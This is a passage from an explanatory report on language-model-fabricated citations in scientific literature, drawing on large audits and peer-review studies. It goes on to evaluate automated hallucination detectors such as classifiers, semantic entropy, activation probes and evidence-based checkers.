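By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 phantom citations in 2025.

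The estimate assumes that ordinary failures would have stayed at their old rate. If databases have become slower to list new work, some of the excess is real papers. Still, the pattern points to language models, because the excess was larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of machine writing (correlation 0.44). In another respect the figure is too low, because the method checks only titles and so counts wrong-source citations and real titles with invented authors as genuine.

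### A few fakes among many real references

One might expect most phantom citations to come from a small number of papers written almost entirely by machine. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite. The table shows how much the share of papers with unmatched references grew over the period they studied, in percentage points:

| Collection | Papers with up to 10% of references unmatched | Papers with at least 50% unmatched |
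|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +3.6 | +0.1 |
| bioRxiv | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| SSRN | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| PubMed Central | +1.4 | +0.02 |

A likely explanation is that authors ask a model for references, receive a mixture of real and invented ones, and don't check them all.

Spot checks usually miss a single invented reference among many real ones. If a paper has 50 references, about the average in the PubMed Central sample, and one is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Spot checks work better on the rare paper full of fakes. If 18 of a paper's 30 references are invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

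### The Lancet audit

In May 2026, The Lancet published another large audit by a team led by Maxim Topaz, whose test of 26 models measured how often they invent titles for biomedical references. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team took 2.5 million articles from PubMed Central and compared each reference with the database record for its identifier. If the two didn't match, the software searched four databases for the title and classed the reference as fabricated if none listed it.

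Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 were fabricated, and they appeared in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. As in Zhao and colleagues' audit, the fabricated references were spread thinly across papers, with 91% of affected papers containing only one or two.

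The audit team could not determine what caused the rise. The timing is consistent with language models being the cause, since papers written with their help would have begun to appear around mid-2024, when the rate started climbing steeply. But the team also lists paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and changes in which journals the archive includes as possible causes. In one surgical journal, the same two authors were listed on 11 papers in a year. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria, which looks more like the work of a paper mill than a researcher's careless use of a chatbot.

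The two audits give very different rates of phantom citations. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for PubMed Central, or about one reference in 370, while the Lancet audit's rate for the end of 2025 works out to roughly one in 7,700. One reason is probably that the Lancet audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, a limitation mentioned in Practical Neurology. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed record, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. The Lancet team also estimated that 91% of its flags were right, but not how many fakes it had missed. Its total is therefore best read as a minimum, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if ordinary unmatched references have become more common.

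Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. In most cases the publishers probably didn't know about the fabricated references, which suggests that few readers had noticed them or that few had reported them.

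### What moderation and peer review remove

Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. The proportion of references that were phantom citations was several times higher in these manuscripts than in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of all phantom citations passed moderation. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably stopped the other 21.2% by rejecting papers that were poor in other ways.

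To study peer review, the researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked the versions later published in journals. Of the phantom citations in the preprints, 85.3% were still there.

The remaining 14.7% is only a rough guide to what reviewers and editors caught. Authors often rewrite their papers between preprint and publication, so some fake references will have disappeared because the passages around them were cut. Correcting for this would require knowing how many real references disappeared from the same papers. The comparison also covers only published papers, so it leaves out manuscripts that journals rejected because a reviewer had found an invented source.

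Zhao and colleagues ranked journals by scientific impact and found markedly fewer phantom citations in the top tenth and markedly more in the bottom tenth. Between those extremes, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

### What the fakes look like

Many phantom citations name real scientists, who tend to be prominent. When Zhao and colleagues could match a cited name to a researcher in the right field, that person had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. This would be expected if a model fills the author field with names that appear often in its training data. A prominent name also makes the reference more convincing, because a reviewer is likely to recognise it.

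In the Lancet audit's worst case, a 2025 paper on ways of rerouting the urinary tract after surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check were fabricated. Each fabricated reference had a title that suited the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists and was dated 2023 or 2024.

Closer analysis shows that phantom citations differ from real ones. Their listed authors were 22.2% less likely to match any known researcher, so models often invent the people as well as the paper. Phantom citations also listed fewer authors. In many fields the most senior scientist is listed last, and the share of phantom citations that followed this convention was 12 percentage points lower. Naser's classifier, which recognised many doubtful references from their text alone, relied partly on similar clues.

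But these are averages over many thousands of references, so they are little help in judging any single one. A real paper may well have two authors in an unusual order, so a reviewer who queried every such reference would mostly be querying real papers.

Authors who let these references through may have had less knowledge to check them with. On arXiv, senior authors on papers with phantom citations had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than authors on similar papers without them. The difference was smaller in PubMed Central, at 27.4%. Papers with more authors also had fewer phantom citations, perhaps because more people had read the reference list.

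### Invented data

Reviewers can search for a cited paper's title to check that it exists, but they have no similar check for invented results because they rarely see the data. They can look for statistical signs that the reported numbers did not come from a real study.

One test uses the table that describes patients at the start of a randomised trial. Because chance alone decides who gets which treatment, the groups should differ in age, weight and so on by about as much as chance predicts. Groups that are far too alike or far too different suggest a problem. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* reports that in Carlisle's survey of 5,087 trials, about 5% more trials than expected had unusually similar or dissimilar groups, often because of reporting errors. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* describes a program that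 automates the test. The program also flagged honest papers, including some that compared groups not formed at random, so a person has to sort these out or the authors have to explain them.

Internal contradictions are another warning sign. Cole, Nowbar and colleagues compared 50 retracted trial reports with 50 others from the same journals, without knowing which was which. They found contradictions in 84% of the retracted reports and 48% of the others. Flagging any paper with three or more contradictions would catch 70% of the retracted reports and wrongly flag 34% of the others. If one paper in a hundred warranted retraction, only about 2% of the flagged papers would. A flag is therefore more useful as a reason to ask for the data than as proof of anything, especially since fewer than half of the 50 retractions were for misconduct.

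Those retracted papers appeared between 1983 and 2012, so their faults came from people rather than language models. Invented data with realistic statistical patterns would pass tests of this kind, just as realistic invented amounts pass a first-digit test, though contradictions might remain.

### Do fakes pass because they are plausible, or because nobody looks?

For phantom citations, the detection rate is the product of two shares:

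d = share of fakes that someone looks up × share of those recognised as fake

Suppose a search exposes 90% of the phantom citations that people look up. If journals catch 14.7% of all phantom citations, then somebody looks up only about 16% of them. On these assumptions, nobody looked up nearly all of the phantom citations that journals miss.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, surveyed researchers, and 23 of the 30 reviewers among them (76.7%) said they did not thoroughly check references. In Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, reviewers described citation checks as a low priority and said they checked only some references. The researchers also read the reviewer guidelines of six leading conferences in AI and human-computer interaction. Only one conference encouraged reviewers to look up cited work, and none explained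 how to judge whether a citation supports its claim.

Checking references is also tedious and seldom turns up a fabrication. At the rates in the two audits, a reviewer of biomedical papers would have to look up about 370 to 7,700 references to find one phantom. Even with software to narrow the search, Xu and colleagues needed 16 people for about a month to examine 2,530 suspicious references, of which 739 were invalid. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, found that only 30 of 464 suspicious references were hallucinated.

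The most direct evidence that nobody looks is that even implausible fakes get through. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 phantom citations that GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. One reference listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another credited John Smith and Jane Doe. These two had hardly any disguise, although Ansari argues that the fakes escaped notice because each combined several kinds. Neither the reviewers nor the papers' authors can have read those entries attentively.

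However, Ansari's collection includes only fakes that got through, so it can't show whether clumsy ones were more likely to be caught. Only two of the 100 contained placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname". If 2% of the phantom citations in submitted papers had such placeholders, reviewers missed those as often as any others. If 10% did, reviewers caught most of them, and plausibility made a large difference to whether a fake got through.

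Plausibility can also affect whether reviewers check references at all, since people who suspect nothing have no reason to search. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 80% of reviewers had never suspected a reference of being fake. That result is consistent with fakes being missed because they are plausible or because nobody checks. An experiment could separate these explanations by planting clumsy and convincing phantom citations in the same manuscripts and asking only half of the reviewers to verify the references. If the reviewers who weren't asked missed both kinds equally often, plausibility would not explain why the convincing ones go undetected.

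Checking doesn't always work either. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (林, 2026), an interview with a Chinese news outlet, Topaz recalls using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that chatbots invent references and checked every reference, but he missed an invented one, which the journal's editor queried. This led him to start the Lancet audit.

Searches may become less reliable as phantom citations spread. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that exist only because other papers cite them. Ansari traced one of the fake NeurIPS references to an earlier preprint with the same false reference, which its authors later corrected. A reviewer who searched for that title could have found it in another paper's reference list and concluded that the work was real.

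Reviewers can also fail for decades to notice that a cited source doesn't support a claim. Fang and colleagues describe a 1980 letter which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Other publications have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. By 2017, fewer than 20% of the citations had acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients, although any reviewer could have read it in a few minutes.

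## Can automated checks find the errors that plausibility hides?

Software can check every claim in a paper, but the errors it catches depend on the information it uses. Some detectors use only the text, some measure how uncertain the model was when it wrote the text, and others compare the text with outside evidence.

### Detectors that read only the text

A simple detector of this kind is a classifier trained on answers labelled true or false. It converts each answer into numbers, such as the average sentence length and the frequency of each word, and learns which numbers go with false answers. It then converts a new answer into numbers in the same way and estimates how likely the answer is to be false, without looking anything up.

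Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *MEDFABRIC* that such classifiers do suspiciously well on MedHallu, an older benchmark of medical questions. The classifiers were right about 80% of the time using style alone and 88% using words and word pairs, where guessing would give 50%. People wrote MedHallu's true answers and a language model wrote the false ones, so a classifier could succeed by recognising machine-written prose. For one question, GPTZero's detector rated the false answer 72% AI-written and the true one 3%.

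MedFabric is designed to remove this clue. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote the true answers in its own style, then made a false version of each by changing a small detail, often a single word. In one pair, the true answer reports increased mortality in trauma patients with head injuries, while the false one reports it in patients without them. GPT-4o also judged each pair, and a false version stayed in the benchmark only if GPT-4o mistakenly preferred it to the true one. This produced 646 pairs.

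On MedFabric, the surface classifiers scored between 31% and 56%. The scores far below 50% probably arose because a classifier was often trained on one answer of a pair and tested on the other, which was nearly identical but had the opposite label.

A language model can do more with the same text because it can use what it learned in training. Kwok and colleagues scored the models by macro F1. An F1 score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for identifying false answers and true ones. On this benchmark, guessing scores about 50%, and giving every answer the same label scores 33.3%.

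When detectors saw only the question and the answer, without the correct passage, none beat GPT-4o's 60.2%. BioMistral, a small model with extra training on medical text, scored 34.3%, so familiarity with the field did not make it a good checker. GPT-4o's score may be unfairly low, because the benchmark was filtered to keep only errors it had already missed. But Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which was not used in the filtering, scored only 57.4%.

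### Finding the error in a scientific answer

ReFACT, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, tests whether models can also locate an error. It contains 1,001 highly rated answers from Reddit's AskScience forum, each paired with a corrupted version. A language model created the corrupted versions by reversing a statement or swapping a term, such as "your RNA" for "your DNA". Human annotators kept only those that were plausible and wrong.

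GPT-4o judged single answers correctly 67% of the time, but it located only 47% of the swapped terms. When the open models pointed to the wrong place, about 61% of their choices were unrelated to the error, often a prominent technical term or a name. A model can therefore correctly judge that an answer contains an error without finding it, and someone who followed its explanation would correct the wrong thing.

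GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.67 to 0.53 and its accuracy from 67% to 60% when it saw the true and false versions side by side, even though they differ only where the error is, which should make the task easier. The order of the answers may be part of the reason. When Kwok and colleagues showed pairs to two Qwen models in both orders, the models gave consistent verdicts only 51–54% of the time. The larger model identified the false answer in both orders for 41% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

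ReFACT tested no models newer than GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. Results for current models do not appear to be available, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best systems would do now.

### Do benchmark scores carry over to other errors?

Marín ran the similarity test described earlier on HaluEval, a widely used set of model-written false answers. The test, which picks the answer closer to the question, identified the false answer in 88–97% of cases, depending on the text encoder, compared with 69–78% for the human-written false answers.

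Marín suspects that HaluEval's false answers carry traces of the instruction to write something false. But Claude's false answers, also written on request, were about as hard to detect as the human ones. A simpler explanation may be that HaluEval's true and false answers differ much more in wording than the human-written pairs do. Their average similarity was as low as 0.10 for some encoders, while the human-written pairs averaged at least 0.72. HaluEval also used different questions.

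Entailment models, another common type of detector, judge whether one text follows from another. The one tested picked out 57.5% of the human-written errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, its AUC was 0.31, so it usually rated the misconception above the true answer. A classifier trained on TruthfulQA's own answers reached 0.73, but Marín attributes that score to style, because the true answers are longer and more hedged.

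Kwok and colleagues found a similar drop when they trained three classifiers on other kinds of medical error and tested them on fabrications. The average F1 score fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Two of the classifiers ended up giving every answer the same label, but DeBERTa only fell from 0.94 to 0.91. So a detector's score on one benchmark is a poor guide to its score on another, though some detectors do transfer.

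### Asking the model again

A detector can also use the model's own uncertainty. The best-known example is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested on six open models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

The software first asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A language model then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. Finally, the software computes how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

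semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group. A model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may sometimes give the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. If six of ten answers are G12C and four are G12D, the entropy is 0.67. If all ten agree, it is zero.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79. A version that treated different wordings as different answers scored 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next, which is nearly the opposite of Kim and colleagues' definition. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

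They also withheld the reference passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. The main result therefore applies to models answering from memory.

### Errors that a model repeats

A model that answers from a document may give the same answer each time. If the retrieved press release gives preliminary revenue of $4.31 billion, the model will probably copy that figure in all ten samples. The entropy of those answers is then zero, even though the filing gives $4.17 billion.

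In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, deliberately misleading passages turned correct answers into confident errors. The models were often wrong in nearly all of 15 attempts, and a measure of uncertainty based on their word probabilities fell when ideally it would have risen.

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, conclude that current uncertainty measures don't reliably indicate whether an answer based on retrieved documents is correct. They set out five conditions that a good measure should meet when the prompt includes documents, and no existing measure met them all.

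Grounding can lower the detection rate for this class of detector when the document is misleading. But correct documents make models right more often, so the net effect on undetected errors depends on how often the search returns misleading ones. An experiment with deliberately false passages can't establish that frequency.

Models also repeat errors when they are given no documents. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on trivia and science questions, sampling 15 extra answers to each. Semantic entropy detected errors with an AUC of 0.82–0.92 when a model's wrong answers varied, but only 0.36–0.54 when they all agreed, which is close to or below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

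That drop is partly built in, as it was in Darshan and colleagues' experiment. Tan and colleagues' results for probes are more informative, because a probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and doesn't depend on repeated answers. Probes trained on one set of questions and tested on the other scored 0.86–0.92 on varying errors but only 0.69–0.79 on repeated ones. The repeated errors evidently looked more like correct answers in the model's activations too.

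Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Someone who relied on semantic entropy would therefore see fewer flags as models grew, while the number of missed errors hardly changed. Context-calibrated confabulation predicts this pattern, although the cause here is model size, not access to real data.

A second model can help catch errors because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on another model's activations, the AUC on repeated errors rose to 0.79–0.88. The advantage would probably shrink if both models had read the same misleading document.

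Common misconceptions also cause repeated errors. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77–0.92 for probes. The model's activations evidently contain some information about correctness that repeated answers don't reveal.

One error can also make the next one harder to detect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long answers by four small Qwen3 models, in which false claims often come in runs. Later false claims in a run were nearly four times as common as first ones, and their semantic entropy was 28–34% lower. This is probably because a model treats a detail it has invented as part of the context and continues confidently from it.

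*Semantic Energy* (2025) describes an alternative measure that improves AUC by more than 13% on average in cases where semantic entropy indicates confidence. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses semantic entropy probes, which estimate the entropy from internal activations instead of repeated sampling. Because the probes estimate the same quantity, they will presumably still miss errors that the model repeats.

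### Comparing the answer with a source

A detector that uses outside evidence can avoid the limit on judging text alone. It typically splits an answer into claims, fetches a passage for each one, and uses a language model to judge whether the passage supports the claim. The provenance checker for research agents is also a detector of this kind, but it searches the agent's files.

Kwok and colleagues tested how much the passage matters by giving two models the same MedFabric answers with different evidence. The table shows their macro F1 scores:

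| Evidence | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage | 91.3% | 71.1% |
| Passage found by a search | 89.5% | 68.2% |
| None | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| Wrong passage | 47.2% | 35.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, a strong model falls from 91% to 35%, but the two scores come from different models. GPT-4o fell to 47.2% when given a wrong passage, still well below its score with no passage.

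How much the correct passage helps depends on the checker. GPT-4o gained 31 points from it, while BioMistral gained only 6. A small entailment model scored only 56.6% even with the correct passage. In a separate breakdown, a typical evidence-based detector caught 82% of reversed comparisons, such as "higher" for "lower", and 77% of changed numbers, but only 59% of negations, such as "without" for "with". Negations are harder to catch because they leave every important word in place, whereas a wrong number conflicts directly with the source.

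Kwok and colleagues conclude that detection depends on whether the evidence is correct, not on how subtle the error is. They found almost no correlation between the number of changed words and the chance of detection. This is weak evidence against the idea that plausibility hides errors, because the filter had already removed the false answers that were easy to recognise. The remaining answers may have been too similar in subtlety for its effect to show.

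Detectors given a wrong passage may still flag errors despite their low scores. Qwen3-4B's macro F1 of 35.0% is close to the 33.3% that a detector gets by giving every answer the same label. It may have flagged almost every answer, since an unrelated passage supports neither version, or it may have accepted almost every answer. Macro F1 can't distinguish these cases, although the reader would get many false alarms in the first and almost no warnings in the second.

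### Why the human reviewers did so badly

Three people with biomedical training also judged 120 of the pairs. They saw the question, a passage from PubMed and both answers, with the differences highlighted. By majority vote they scored 53.3%, barely better than guessing; individually, they scored between 54% and 58%. The paper calls them expert clinicians but says that licensed clinicians would give a firmer estimate.

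Kwok and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to passages that didn't contain the contradicting fact. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's score of 89.5% when it used passages from a search that found the right passage at least 93% of the time. Either the reviewers saw shorter or worse passages than GPT-4o did, or they made poor use of similar ones. The result shows that people can miss one-word medical errors even with the word highlighted, but it doesn't show how they would do with the full source.

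Some of the supposed errors may not have been errors. After checking the 73 disputed pairs against the full documents, the researchers had confirmed 85.8% of the sampled fabrications. Most of the others were additions that the source neither stated nor contradicted. Leaving out the unconfirmed cases raised the reviewers' score to 58.5%, so those cases explain only part of the reviewers' difficulty.

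GPT-4o generated these errors on request, and the filter kept the ones that fooled a judge. Because the errors were selected to be difficult, the detectors' results don't show how many of a model's ordinary medical errors they would miss.

### When the writer and the checker make the same search

A checker that searches the same documents as the writer may retrieve the same misleading text. Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" from a source that defined "moral turpitude". A checker that ran the same search could find that source again and accept it as support for the answer.

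Suppose the writer's search returns a near-match instead of the right document for one question in ten. If the checker uses an independent search with the same failure rate, both searches will fail on about one question in a hundred. If the checker repeats the writer's search, both will fail on one in ten.

Kwok and colleagues did not test this arrangement. Their wrong passages were mostly unrelated to the question. A near-match could be more harmful because it would seem to confirm the false answer. Checking an authoritative record directly, such as the company's filing in the revenue example, avoids the problem when such a record exists.

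### Passing doubtful cases to people

If detectors fail when the evidence is wrong, they could withhold a verdict when the evidence looks doubtful. Kwok and colleagues tested a simple version of this, which they call a retrieval-confidence gate. The gate scores the overlap in distinctive words between the question and the passage from 0 to 1, and sends the case to a person if the score is too low.

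They tested it on a pool in which half the passages were correct and half were wrong:

| Cases the detector judged | Macro F1 on those cases |
|---|---|
| 100% | 61.0% |
| 76% | 65.7% |
| 60% | 70.7% |
| 50% | 74.2% |

At the strictest setting, the detector had the correct passage for 99% of the cases it judged. But half of all cases went to people, and the score of 74.2% excludes them. People given the same passages might do no better than the three reviewers, so they would need time to find the right source.

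The test cases were also easy to separate. Similarity to the question averaged 0.37 for correct passages and 0.03 for wrong ones, so almost any threshold between them would work. A near-match shares many words with the question, so it could easily pass the gate. Examples include a passage on "moral turpitude" for a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", or last year's filing for a question about this year's revenue.

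### What each kind of check costs

Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, timed several detectors on answers based on retrieved documents. Their own method compares the model's internal activations with a numerical summary of the retrieved passage and flags answers that lie too far from it. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, with the errors that each approach seems likely to leave:

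| Detector | Time per answer | AUC | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | Almost none | 0.72 | Fluent errors the model is confident about |
| Internal activations | Under 4 milliseconds | 0.88–0.94 | Claims that the passage only partly supports |
| Ten repeated answers | 28.5 seconds | 0.87 | Errors the model repeats |
| GPT-4o with the passage | 5.3 seconds | 0.95 | False claims that a wrong passage supports |

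Monitoring a model's activations was thousands of times faster than repeated sampling and at least as accurate, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

These scores come from fairly easy cases, because the researchers created the unfaithful answers by swapping in contradictory passages. They also ran a harder test with passages that were on topic but incomplete. On questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, their method's AUC for Llama 3 was 0.99 with contradictory passages and 0.86 with incomplete ones. The method most often failed when an answer shared many words with a passage that didn't fully support it.

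Results also vary greatly with the model under test. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from four very small models. The best, in which the model evaluated its own answers, had an AUC of only 0.69. Three others, including semantic entropy and a judge model, tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones, so a team would need to test such a detector before relying on it.

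Cherif also tested choosing a cheaper or more expensive detector for each question based on the question's features. This cut the cost by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality.

Using the model's uncertainty to decide which answers to check against a source would be riskier. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 60 vary between attempts and 40 don't. If an uncertainty check flags 80% of the varying errors but only 10% of the repeated ones, 52 errors will reach the source check. Even a perfect source check would miss the other 48, including 36 that the model repeats with confidence.
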